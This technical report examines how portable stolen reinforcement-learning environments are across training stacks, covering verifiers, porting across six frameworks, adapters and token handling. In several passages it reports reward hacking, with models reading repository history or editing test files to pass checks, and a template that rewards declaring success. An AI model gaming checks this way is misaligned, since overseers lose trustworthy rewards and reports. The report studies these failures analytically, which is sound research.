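# How portable stolen reinforcement learning environments are across training stacks

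## What an environment contains and what it means to move one

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, the problems come in packages called environments. An environment contains a set of tasks, the tools the model may use on them, the reward code that scores its attempts, and a sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine where each attempt starts from a clean state.

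Good environments are scarce. The KwaiKAT Team wrote in its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) that a shortage of reproducible environments, reliable rewards and useful training records limits its coding model, KAT-Coder, more than model size does. The team's automated builder initially turned code repositories into working environments 16.5% of the time, and giving it templates and a library of past successes raised that rate to 57.2%.

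A finished suite of environments is worth stealing if the thief can use it. If it works in any lab's training stack (the trainer, inference engine, sandbox service, storage and scheduling taken together), the files are valuable on their own and the owner has to guard them. If it works only with the owner's search index, container registry and judge models (language models that score attempts), a thief who takes only the files leaves much of the value behind. Another question is whether a rival would find stolen environments easier to use than stolen pretraining code, the software for the earlier phase in which a model learns from raw text. No public account describes a stolen suite being used in a rival's training run, so the evidence comes from people who moved environments lawfully.

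### The training loop

One pass through the loop begins when the trainer, the software that updates the model's weights, picks a task from an index. The sandbox service starts a fresh container with the task's files in their starting state. The harness, a program that sits between the model and the task, writes the system prompt, lists the available tools and sends both to the inference engine, which generates the model's next tokens. If those tokens contain a tool call, such as a shell command, the harness runs it in the sandbox, adds the output to the context and requests more tokens. This continues until the model finishes or time runs out. The complete record of the attempt is called a rollout. A verifier (code, a judge model, or both) then inspects the result and returns a number, the reward. The trainer uses a batch of scored rollouts to update the weights, the inference engine loads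 the new weights, and the next batch begins.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, built at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, for training coding agents. Each batch held 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, for a total of 512. In one set of trials, an attempt took about 15 minutes on average, and the exchange between model and sandbox took up 91% of that time.

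Whether the harness is part of the environment is partly a matter of definition. NVIDIA includes it on the page for its environment library, NeMo Gym, along with the dataset, the verifier and the per-task state. Du and colleagues also include it in their mathematics. For questions of theft, it makes more sense to treat the harness separately, because labs run the same tasks through several harnesses and a thief could easily take the tasks without the harness the owner trained on. The KwaiKAT Team, for example, randomly varies tool names and prompt formats during training.

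### What Gym's interface covered

The idea that any learner should work with any environment is older than language-model agents. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) released a collection of small problems (Atari games, board games, simulated robots, a pole balanced on a cart) behind a common interface with two main calls. `reset()` starts an episode and returns the first observation. Each later call to `step(action)` carries out one action and returns the next observation, a reward, a flag that shows whether the episode has ended, and some extra information.

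*OpenAI Gym* describes its design as "Environments, not agents", meaning that it standardised the environment and left the agent entirely to the user. *Gymnasium* (2024), a later standard library, has the same two methods, `reset` and `step`, and also declares the spaces of valid observations and actions. This kind of environment takes almost no work to move, because the cart and pole are a few lines of physics inside one process, and any training program that can call two functions can use them.

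Brockman and colleagues raised an environment's version number whenever its behaviour changed, for example from CartPole-v0 to CartPole-v1, because results from before and after the change would not be comparable. They did this even though the software had almost no outside dependencies.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, calls the analogy between Gym and language-model environments tight. Both have the same basic parts, which are a reset, an action, an observation and a reward, but these parts are much more complex in language-model environments. In Gym's cart-and-pole problem, the state is four numbers and the action is a push left or right. In a coding environment, the state is a filesystem with its installed packages, and the action is text that a program must parse into a command. Another program controls how much of the history the model sees on the next turn.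 The reward often comes only after the episode has ended, from a test suite or a judge model.

The signature of `step` doesn't show what the function depends on. It is the same whether the function does arithmetic or queries a judge model on the owner's private cluster. So conformity to an interface, whether Gym's or a current framework's, is weak evidence that a stolen environment would work elsewhere.

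### One repair task, in files and services

A common task in coding environments is to fix a bug in a real software project. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of task in *SWE-bench* as a test for models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, came with tests and installed without errors. Labs now also train models on similar tasks.

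Each task starts from a base commit, the snapshot of the repository just before the human fix. On average, the snapshot has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests. The model also gets a problem statement, the text of the original bug report, which is around 195 words long, and must edit the code to fix the bug. The human fix, called the gold patch or reference solution, changes 33 lines on average.

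The verifier applies the model's edit, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. At least one test must be a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the broken code and passes after the fix. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) also defines the pass-to-pass test, which passes both before and after the fix and so catches a repair that breaks something else.

Du and colleagues show one such task, a repair to a project called sepal_ui, stored as a small folder. Anyone who copies the folder gets a recipe for the container, a script that runs the verifier, the held-out tests, a parser that reads the test output, and a record containing the gold patch and the lists of tests that must pass. They also get a short manifest that sets the requirements at one processor, 4 GB of memory, and up to 3,000 seconds each for the attempt and the scoring.

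The folder does not include the operating system, the repository or its packages. These are in a prebuilt container image, which the recipe's first line points to and the manifest identifies only by name. Du and colleagues transferred 21.6 GB when they fetched 100 images in the conventional way. Their training pool had 2,699 tasks, so at a similar size per image the full set would approach 600 GB, compared with a few text files per task. A thief who took only the text would have to rebuild the images, and the KwaiKAT Team's success rates suggest that many rebuilds would fail at first, although a thief with a working recipe would still start well ahead of a builder without one.

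The safeguards against cheating are also outside the folder. During the attempt, the sandbox in *LEGO-RL* contains only the repository, and the tests are added after the model has stopped. A separate process that the model cannot alter restricts network access, and the system hides the repository's history, which may include the fix. Before these defences were in place, Du and colleagues recorded models reading the history at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and editing the test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means earning the reward by exploiting the setup instead of doing the task. If a rival ran the same folder in a sandbox with weaker defences, the environment would still run, but it would reward the model for cheating.

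How much else stays behind depends on the kind of task. One database environment in NVIDIA's catalogue compares the model's query results with the correct ones in ordinary SQLite files, which are copied with the folder. Other environments in the catalogue need a judge model to grade short answers, a web search tool, or access to US company filings. For one set of research-level physics problems, an outside company's service scores the answers. A thief can often replace such a service, but the replacement will not grade exactly as the original did.

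### From rewards to learning

To see what goes wrong when a verifier misbehaves, it helps to know what the trainer does with the rewards. A widely used family of methods compares attempts at the same task with one another. Say the model makes eight attempts at the repair task and three pass. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, and their mean is 3/8 = 0.375. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that mean:

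- a passing attempt gets 1 − 0.375 = +0.625
- a failing attempt gets 0 − 0.375 = −0.375

The trainer makes the token choices in the three passing attempts more likely and those in the five failing attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages, which sum to zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that only subtracting the group's mean reward, as here, is the variant known as Dr. GRPO. Standard GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.484, which gives advantages of roughly +1.29 and −0.77. In both variants, the model learns from differences in reward within the group.

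Suppose a rival copies the task and rebuilds its container, but one package that the tests import is missing. The model works on the bug as before and perhaps fixes it. The test script starts, fails at the import and stops. The parser finds no passing tests, and the verifier returns 0. All eight attempts end this way, so the mean is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the task contributes nothing to the model's update. No process has crashed, and the rival has used about two hours of sandbox time, at the average Du and colleagues measured.

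A group of eight zeros does not stand out, because healthy runs contain many of them. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of size G is unanimous (all successes or all failures) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of success on one attempt. On a large set of mathematics problems with measured solve rates, 44% of groups of eight were unanimous. A task that the model solves three times in eight should produce eight failures only about 2% of the time, so a rival who knew the old pass rate would soon get suspicious. However, that rate is in the owner's training logs, which a thief may or may not have.

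*Beyond Final Code* (2025), a study of how coding agents fail, found a similar problem in SWE-bench, a public benchmark. All eight agents in the study failed three tasks because of faults in the platform. In one task, every agent passed every test, but the system still marked the result as unresolved. In the other two, the tests failed to set up or to load.

The obvious defence is to run the gold patch through the verifier before training. *CodeMidas* (2026), a pipeline that builds coding tasks out of existing code, does this in six fresh containers per task: two with the unsolved starting code, which must both fail, and four with the reference solution, which must all pass. This check would reveal the missing package at once. Since the gold patch was in the stolen folder, the rival can run the same check. Silent failures like this delay a competent thief a little, but I doubt they protect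 the owner much beyond that.

Faults that affect only some attempts are harder to catch. The KwaiKAT Team found that settings from its remote sandboxes were overriding the system's own, so some verifiers read the wrong values and gave wrong verdicts on 6–7% of samples. A wrong verdict does more harm than a silent group. If one of the three passes among the eight attempts is wrongly marked as a fail, the mean drops to 0.25 and that attempt receives −0.25 instead of +0.625, so the trainer pushes the model away from a correct solution. An audit of early rollouts found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. The team had first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. Fixing the sandbox brought the error rate below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times rarer.

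That team was working on its own stack and could ask the people who wrote it. A rival with a stolen suite would have to do the same debugging without that help. Automatic checks help only to a degree. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a check that a value is a valid number within the expected range will still pass one that is out of date or rounded.

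### Three tests of portability

In this report, portability means how well an environment passes three tests in the new stack: it runs, it scores attempts as it did before, and it improves the new owner's model. The same tests apply to every case below.

**It runs.** The containers start, the tools respond and the verifier returns a reward. Most tasks in a decent suite should run after a move, but some will not. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) replaced the usual containers with a lighter form of isolation and skipped several SWE-bench tasks because of environment problems that were hard to resolve. One of them, astropy-8872, is also among the three tasks that all eight agents in *Beyond Final Code* failed to solve. So a task that fails after a move may already have been broken.

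A ported environment should give the same attempt the same reward as it did in the old stack. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which documents the porting of many benchmarks to a common format, reports that small differences in prompts, base images or scoring scripts can shift scores by several points even when the tasks are unchanged. A port passes the paper's parity experiment only if the same agent and model, run with the same settings on both versions, get average scores that agree within their statistical error. A thief cannot run the original version, and so can make this comparison only if the stolen files include old scores or rollouts. Running each task's gold patch, or reference solution, is an imperfect substitute. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), 75 of 80 tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro reproduced their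 expected result when the researchers ran each task's gold patch and tests.

A port that exactly reproduces an environment's scoring also reproduces its scoring errors. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks, and found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes.

**It improves the new owner's model.** This is the test a thief cares about, and an environment can pass the other two and still fail it, because difficulty depends on the model. Suppose the original owner's model solves a task three times in eight and the rival's weaker model solves it one time in twenty. By Bay and Yearick's formula, about two thirds of the rival's groups of eight will have the same result on every attempt, and the model will learn nothing from them. A much stronger model has the same problem with groups in which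 every attempt passes.

Du and colleagues report two runs that used the same harness, OpenHands, but had very different results. In one, a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the benchmark, rose from 64.0% to 70.4%. In the other, an older model's average training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050, and by the end it was barely calling its tools. Broken containers do not explain the drop, since sandbox setup failures never exceeded 1.6% of rollouts in the later part of that run. The two runs used different models and task pools, so they are an illustration rather than a controlled comparison.

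### The comparison with pretraining code

Pretraining code feeds a large body of text through a model that learns to predict the next token. It has no tasks, sandboxes or verifiers, and most of the engineering goes into making it run quickly across thousands of chips. Roitman's handbook describes parts such as a data pipeline, mixed-precision arithmetic, fast links between processors, and FlashAttention, a routine for one of the model's core calculations. FlashAttention's third version is for NVIDIA's Hopper chips and its fourth is for the later Blackwell generation. The code therefore depends most closely on hardware, and a rival with different chips may have to rewrite some of the most heavily tuned parts. Environments mostly do not depend on hardware in this way. NeMo Gym itself needs no graphics processor and runs on an ordinary development machine, although some of its environments do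 need one, and container images target a particular family of processors. Pretraining code is easier to check after a move, because a single number, the prediction error, should fall along much the same curve on the new machines as on the old. By contrast, a suite of several thousand tasks has several thousand verifiers, and any of them can go wrong while the rest keep working.

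## One environment written for six frameworks

One way to test an environment's portability is to rewrite it for another framework and note what has to change. Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, did this for six frameworks in *The ultimate guide to RL environments* and published the code as RL_Envs_101. Here, a framework is a library that standardizes how an environment declares its tools, starts an attempt and reports a reward, so a trainer can use many environments without custom code for each.

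The project's page, HuggingEnvs, lists three environments. In Wordle, the model guesses five-letter words with one tool, and the whole game is plain Python. The Jupyter agent has four tools and runs real code in a sandbox from E2B, an outside provider. In Desktop, the model looks at the screen of a Linux desktop and operates it with 19 tools. HuggingEnvs describes the versions as "Same logic, six dialects", but for Desktop it links to hosted copies only in OpenEnv and ORS.

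### What the port kept and what it changed

The rules of the game, or the calls that operate the sandbox, can stay in one shared Python file. The project also publishes porting instructions for coding agents. Both *generate-ors-env* (2026), listed on skills.sh, and the NeMo Gym set, *generate-nemo-gym-env* (2026), require the agent to wrap the shared file and never copy its logic into the framework's folder.

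The wrapper changes from one framework to the next. In ORS, the guess is a function marked as a tool, and it returns text, a reward and a flag for whether the game is over. In NeMo Gym, the trainer calls the function by sending requests to a web address. In SkyRL Gym and GEM, the environment's `step` function has to extract the guess from the text that the model wrote. This last difference also affects the model, which may have to write different tokens to make the same move.

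The table shows the differences that cost work, along with the fault that Kolavi and colleagues list for each framework.

| Framework and maker | Where the environment runs | Source of tasks | Reward timing | Integration fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEnv (Meta, Hugging Face) | Separate server | The user | Built-in rubric | Protocol changes between versions can break adapters |
| ORS, the Open Reward Standard (General Reasoning) | Separate server | A task list on the server | With each tool call | The client library mishandles addresses and needs a workaround |
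| NeMo Gym (NVIDIA) | Separate server | A file that a command-line tool prepares | After the episode | The verifier rejects rollouts in an unexpected format |
| Verifiers (Prime Intellect) | Inside the trainer's process | A Hugging Face dataset | Built-in rubric | An environment cannot start without its dataset |
| SkyRL Gym (NovaSky, Berkeley) | Inside the trainer's process | The user | External function | `step` returns a different data type from the expected one |
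| GEM (Axon-RL) | Inside the trainer's process | A built-in registry | External function | The package may be missing, so the code must check for it |

Most of these faults stop the program with an error, so they take much less work to track down than the wrong verdicts that the KwaiKAT Team first blamed on its learning algorithm. Even people who know the frameworks well get such details wrong. Kolavi and colleagues' installation table lists the package for ORS as ors-sdk, but according to the project's own porting instructions, no such package exists and the right one is openreward.

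### Server or in-process

Kolavi and colleagues consider the choice between a server and an in-process library the biggest difference among the six frameworks. A server usually runs in its own container, on a cheap machine without GPUs, and the trainer needs only a small client to connect to it. An in-process environment is a Python object inside the training program. It starts in under a millisecond, but it shares the trainer's installed packages.

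A Python installation normally holds one version of each package. If the environment needs an old version of numpy, a numerical library, and the trainer needs a new one, one of them breaks. A crash in the environment can also crash the training worker. NeMo Gym is a server, but Kolavi and colleagues still rate its risk of version conflicts as high, because it requires Python 3.12 and the Ray library, which requires specific versions of many other packages.

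A stolen environment that runs as a server in a container is therefore easier to use, since its packages come with it. With an in-process environment, the rival has to reconcile the environment's packages with its own or put the environment behind a server. Using a server probably adds little overhead, since in the comparison's scaling benchmark a server handled as many sessions inside a container as outside one.

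### Who supplies the tasks

In Verifiers, a task is a row in a dataset with a `prompt` column and, optionally, an answer. ORS and NeMo Gym set the task format on the server. OpenEnv and SkyRL Gym have no required format, so they can use any source of tasks, but someone has to connect each new one by hand.

For agent tasks, the row only points to a folder of files, much like the one for the sepal_ui repair. Kolavi and colleagues give the example of SETA, a set of 1,376 terminal tasks written for ORS. Each SETA folder also has a file of weights used to convert the test results into a reward. To move such a set into another framework, an engineer writes one script that converts the old layout to the new one and runs it on every task.

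The work of converting stolen environments grows with the number of formats and hardly at all with the number of tasks. A suite of 10,000 tasks in one consistent house format needs one mapping, while ten suites of 1,000 tasks from ten teams with different habits might need ten. Any large lab has good reason to standardise its environments internally, but doing so also makes them easier for a thief to convert.

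### When the reward fires

Suppose the model wins a game of Wordle on its fourth guess. The six frameworks handle the reward in four ways:

- In ORS, every tool call returns a reward, so the trainer receives 0, 0, 0 and then 1.
- In NeMo Gym, the trainer receives nothing during the game. Afterwards it sends the whole record to a verifier, which returns 1.
- In SkyRL Gym and GEM, the user writes a scoring function, with no ready-made scoring parts to build it from.
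- In OpenEnv and Verifiers, a rubric object computes the reward. It can combine several scores with weights, for example a unit test and a judge model's opinion of the explanation.

For a simple win or loss, all four give the same final number, so porting the reward is routine. Partial credit is harder to port. Suppose one attempt earns 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.5 over four tool calls, and another earns 0, 0, 0 and 1. Both total 1.0. If the new framework scores only the finished episode, the porter can add up the steps, but the trainer then receives only the total and not the reward for each step.

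Two versions of the same game can also reward different things, so a shared name doesn't show that they train a model in the same way. Hugging Face's Wordle environment comes from TextArena, a collection of text games, and returns 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Axon-RL's *Environments* explains that GEM has its own versions of many TextArena games, with denser rewards. If four attempts all lose but some come closer to the word than others, win-or-lose scoring gives all four 0 and the model learns nothing from them. A denser reward might give them 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The mean is then 0.4 and the advantages are +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4, so the trainer pushes the model towards the closest attempt. Hugging Face, however, found that binary rewards gave a cleaner training signal on Wordle and Sudoku.

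### Who ends the episode

In all six frameworks as Kolavi and colleagues tested them, the trainer runs the loop and the environment only responds. The trainer generates tokens, finds the tool calls, executes them and determines when to stop. An episode typically ends when the model calls a tool such as `submit_solution()` or reaches a length limit. This arrangement moves between the frameworks almost unchanged.

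GEM has separate flags for an episode that finished and one that hit a limit, while some other frameworks have a single `done` flag. Porting from two flags to one loses the distinction, and anyone whose trainer treats timeouts differently from failures would have to restore it.

Porting an environment gets harder when a full coding harness, such as OpenCode or Claude Code, runs the conversation from inside the sandbox. The harness decides when to compress the context, when to retry a failed tool call and when the task is over. The trainer still needs a record of every turn, including the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. Kolavi and colleagues say that collecting this record takes new work for each harness. Their six-way comparison does not cover this arrangement.

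### Adapters between libraries

Adapters can translate between frameworks and trainers, so nobody has to write each environment six times. Connecting six frameworks directly to five trainers would take 30 adapters (6 × 5), but connecting them all through one shared interface would take only 11 (6 + 5).

Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains that TRL, the company's training library, accepts any Python class with a `reset` method and turns the class's other public methods into tools for the model. Environments from OpenEnv, from the OpenReward platform built on ORS, and from Harbor, a library for running agents in containers, all fit this interface, so the trainer can use them interchangeably.

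The documentation includes a Wordle adapter about 35 lines long. It passes the model's guess to a remote server and returns the feedback. Most of the remaining code handles small mismatches between the server and the trainer. The server returns the full game history each turn, so the adapter removes what the model has already seen. It sets the reward to zero if the feedback contains a specific English phrase about an invalid move. If the model tries to guess after the game has ended, the adapter raises an error, which the trainer shows to the model as "Game over."

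An engineer who forgot to cut the history would get no error message. Over six guesses, the model would read 21 rounds of feedback (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) instead of six. TRL's length limit counts tool results as well as the model's own tokens, so long games could hit the limit before the last guess, and the trainer would score them as losses. Reading all 35 lines closely would reveal the mistake. In a suite with hundreds of tools, the quickest way to find it is to read some complete rollouts.

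NVIDIA's *Ecosystem* page lists NeMo Gym adapters that load environments from Aviary, Harbor, OpenEnv, Reasoning Gym and Verifiers, along with connections to the trainers NeMo RL, OpenRLHF and Unsloth. A connection to another trainer, VeRL, was still in progress on that page, but NVIDIA listed it as supported by June 2026. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2026) provides short example scripts for using it with five training frameworks.

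These libraries change quickly. NVIDIA's *environment list* links to separate documentation for seven releases of NeMo Gym, from 0.2.1 to 0.7.0, and an adapter written for one release may need changes to work with the next. This affects a thief less than an ordinary user, because a stolen copy does not change and the thief can keep running the release it was written for.

### OpenEnv and the limits of a common socket

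OpenEnv's backers want it to be the common interface that everyone uses. Meta and Hugging Face launched it in October 2025 with *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025). On 8 June 2026, Hugging Face announced in *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) that a committee of nine organisations would coordinate the project. They include Prime Intellect and NVIDIA, which make two of the other frameworks in the comparison. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation has since added Microsoft and RadixArk to the list, but still warns users to expect bugs and changing interfaces.

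The committee's standard covers how developers package and deploy an environment and how a trainer communicates with it. It deliberately leaves out how to define a reward and how to run the training loop. A month earlier, Kolavi and colleagues had grouped OpenEnv with the frameworks that have built-in rubrics, so it was still unsettled where the reward belongs. For someone with a stolen suite, the standard helps with the first test of portability, whether the environment runs, but does little for the other two. The backers seem aware of this gap, because they plan to include a way to measure an environment's quality and its contribution to a model's learning.

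The backers also argue in their announcement that a shared interface can't supply the close fit between a model and its harness. They say frontier labs train the two to fit each other "like hand in glove". GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved partly because their developers trained them to use Codex and Claude Code, their respective harnesses. A model can generalise to other harnesses to some extent, but the backers believe it is most efficient to train it on the one it will use.

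If that is right, a rival could connect every stolen environment to its trainer and still lack part of what made the suite valuable to the owner. The announcement includes no measurements and promotes a tool for open models, so it is weak evidence of how large that part is. The missing part also matters less to a rival with its own harness, because that rival would want to train its model on the stolen tasks through that harness anyway.

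### No standard protocol, yet the environment ports

Kolavi and colleagues write that there is no standard protocol for how language models interact with environments, but that the same environment can be ported across all six frameworks. Without a standard, somebody has to write a translation, and they found that this was always possible. They conclude that the choice of framework affects convenience far more than it affects what an environment can do.

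That conclusion is believable for the environments they built. Hugging Face is a partner in one of the six frameworks, which is a reason for some caution, but anyone can run the public code. It is unclear how far the result extends to a lab's private suite.

The conditions were close to ideal for porting. Kolavi and colleagues wrote the environments themselves, kept the logic in a shared file so that it would be easy to wrap, and could look up anything they had forgotten. The Jupyter agent used only one outside service, a sandbox open to any customer. A lab's engineers have no reason to make their code this easy to move. Their reward code may call an internal judge model or read a setting from the company's cluster, and a thief would have to find every line that does so.

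The scoring was also minimal. In the porting instructions for NeMo Gym, the template for a simple game checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the output. The template for a desktop environment rewards the model for calling `terminate(success)`, that is, for declaring that it succeeded. In the ORS instructions, the template for a stateful sandbox has placeholders instead of rewards. These are reasonable starting points for a tutorial, but a model trained on the desktop template would soon learn to declare success on its first turn. The hard part of building a valuable environment is writing a verifier that resists this kind of reward hacking, and these templates don't show how well such a verifier would port to another framework.

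The guide compares the frameworks on ten points, including how to write an environment, where it runs and how it scales. These points don't cover whether the six versions give the same attempt the same reward, or whether a model learns equally well from each. The comparison is therefore good evidence that small environments will run after a port, but it provides almost no evidence on the other two tests.

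### Coding agents as porters

People no longer have to write most of the translation. Kolavi and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote a complete Wordle environment for all six frameworks in a single session. The three in-process versions took minutes, while the three server versions needed more rounds of work on container recipes and deployment settings. This is an anecdote rather than a measured trial, and Wordle is the easiest of the three environments.

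The project has since turned the process into reusable instructions. *RL Env From Description* (2026), on skills.sh, explains how to port a working environment from one framework to others. By default it produces versions for OpenEnv, ORS, Verifiers and NeMo Gym, and adds SkyRL Gym and GEM only if the user asks.

Better evidence on what agents can do comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's results came out in late November, roughly 6.5 months after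 the guide was published in early May. At that doubling rate, the horizon would have grown by a factor of 2^(6.5/3.6), or about 3.5, since the Wordle session.

The exact horizon is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the new figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Writing a 35-line adapter would take a person far less than even 12 hours.

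Writing an adapter also resembles the tasks METR uses. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, those tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. The human completion times come from people with little prior context, comparable to a new hire. A rival's engineer with a stolen suite has similarly little context. The target framework has public documentation, and the gold patches show whether a coding task still works, so an agent can keep revising the adapter until the patches pass.

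Repeated attempts help less than the 50% figure might suggest. If every attempt were an independent coin flip, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under that pattern, retries could raise the success rate to only about two thirds. In a large suite, there would probably be some tasks that agents cannot port, which the rival could give to people or drop.

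People who work with agents have become faster too. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent up to eight hours speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a small trial of a new method with only one task, but that task resembles fitting unfamiliar code into a training stack.

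All this makes it easier to get a stolen environment running. It is harder to rely on an agent to make sure the environment still scores work as it did before. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Replacing a judge model that stayed on the owner's cluster is a messy task, and the agent can't check the replacement automatically unless the thief also took old scores.

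## What the trainer needs from an environment: the Miles system

A training run can fail even if an adapter passes every message correctly between a stolen environment and a rival's trainer. The trainer learns from the exact tokens the model generated and the probability of each one, but many environments exchange only text with the model. Miles, an open-source training system from OpenEnv committee member RadixArk, shows where this information comes from and who has to record it.

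Miles generates rollouts with the SGLang inference engine and updates the weights with either Megatron-LM or PyTorch FSDP. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1*, an August 2026 announcement on the research organisation's blog, lists integrations with Harbor, NeMo Gym, OpenEnv, Verifiers and HUD, a framework for computer-use environments. RadixArk's technical report, also titled *Miles v0.1* (2026), followed in September. RadixArk's engineers ran four sandbox providers (AgentENV, Daytona, E2B and Modal) across Harbor, HUD, NeMo Gym and OpenEnv, but they still describe these integrations as experimental.

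### Three layers instead of one interface

RadixArk decided against a single interface for all environments because frameworks differ in how much they do. Some only run the episode, which means passing messages to the model, executing its tool calls and scoring the result. Others also assemble batches, compute rewards across a group of attempts and record tokens. A single interface would either restrict the simpler frameworks or repeat work the others already do.

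Miles therefore has three nested layers, and each adapter replaces one of them. The table shows which component does each job when a framework connects at a given layer.

| Job | Agent function (innermost) | Generate function | Rollout function (outermost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the loop between model and environment | Framework | Framework | Framework |
| Record the rollout and its tokens | Miles | Framework | Framework |
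| Compute rewards that need the whole group | Miles | Miles | Framework |
| Supply the tasks | Miles | Miles | Framework |
| Group and filter the batch | Miles | Miles | Framework |
| Run the model, compute advantages, update weights | Miles | Miles | Miles |
| Existing adapters | Harbor, NeMo Gym, OpenEnv | HUD, Strands Agents, τ-bench | Verifiers |

Some rewards can only be computed from the whole group, such as a reward that ranks the attempts against each other. Miles always subtracts the group's mean reward itself, in a separate step.

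In its end-to-end example run, RadixArk used the innermost layer to train GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, on command-line tasks from the public benchmark Terminal-Bench 2. The OpenEnv adapter connected the tasks to Miles. Each task ran in a Daytona sandbox built from its official image, and its own test script scored the result. Over 100 training steps, the average reward rose from 0.438 to 0.556. RadixArk cautions that, with only one run, this rise can't be distinguished from ordinary variation between runs. Still, the example shows that tasks written by other people can run and return rewards in a large training system they were not built for.

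### What the trainer does with each token

The trainer needs tokens and probabilities because of how it computes an update:

1. The inference engine reads the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered pieces of text. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and records the token's number and probability.
2. The harness converts the tokens into text to find and run any tool call, and the output joins the prompt for the next turn.
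3. After the verifier has returned a reward, the trainer runs the whole token sequence through its own copy of the model and computes its own probability for each generated token.
4. The trainer divides its probability by the recorded one and uses the ratio to weight that token's part of the update.

For a token x_t that follows the context x_<t, the ratio is

r_t = π_train(x_t | x_<t) / π_rollout(x_t | x_<t)

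where π_train is the trainer's probability and π_rollout is the inference engine's. If a token had a probability of 0.50 when the engine picked it and the trainer computes 0.51, the ratio is 1.02. The current model would choose that token slightly more often than the sampling model did, so the trainer gives it slightly more weight.

The ratio would be exactly 1 if both programs held the same weights and did the same arithmetic. In practice they use different low-level routines, number formats and batch sizes, so their rounding errors differ.

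Small differences in token probabilities can compound over a long rollout, because the probability ratio for a whole sequence is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the trainer's probability is 2% higher on each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the sequence is 1.02^1000, or about 4 × 10^8. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes every error goes in the same direction. If each token's error were randomly 2% up or 2% down, the product would fall between about 0.43 and 1.54 two times out of three.

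Trainers avoid using the raw product of the token ratios. By default, the correction in Miles weights each token by its own ratio, capped at 2. An alternative setting gives zero weight to any token whose ratio is outside the allowed range. Both limit the damage from a few tokens with extreme ratios, but neither helps if the trainer has the wrong tokens.

### How text loses the tokens

LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), written by the Miles team, explains how a rollout that passes through text can end up as different tokens. A tokenizer always splits a given string the same way, but a model can produce the same string from different tokens. Suppose the model generates the tokens "Hel" and "lo". The harness saves the text "Hello", which the tokenizer later encodes as a single token. The trainer then computes the probability of a token the model never generated, and has no recorded probability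 to compare it with.

Tool calls cause a similar problem. A model may write a call without spaces after the colons and commas. If the harness parses the call and writes it out again with spaces, the result has the same meaning but different tokens.

The chat template, which turns a list of messages into one prompt, can also delete text. The default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove the model's reasoning from before the latest user message. The Terminus-2 harness sends terminal output as user messages, so each new output causes the template to remove reasoning that was in the model's context when it chose its earlier actions.

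*Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds that re-encoding can move the boundary between the model's words and the tool's output. The trainer is supposed to learn only from what the model wrote. If the boundary moves, it may train on some of the tool's tokens or skip some of the model's.

These faults often produce no error message. According to Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), the first sign may be an occasional unexplained spike in the training loss. Someone training on an unfamiliar stolen suite could easily blame the tasks for the spike.

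### Token-in, token-out

The remedy, known as token-in, token-out, is to keep the original tokens and never rebuild them from text. In Hugging Face's version, the training loop adds each generated token to a running buffer. It converts the tokens to text to find tool calls but never converts that text back. The loop encodes only the tool's output, by formatting a dummy conversation with and without the output and appending the difference to the buffer.

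This works if adding a tool result leaves the earlier part of the formatted conversation unchanged. Hugging Face checked the templates of 19 open model families and found that 18 already met this condition. Qwen3's needed a one-line change.

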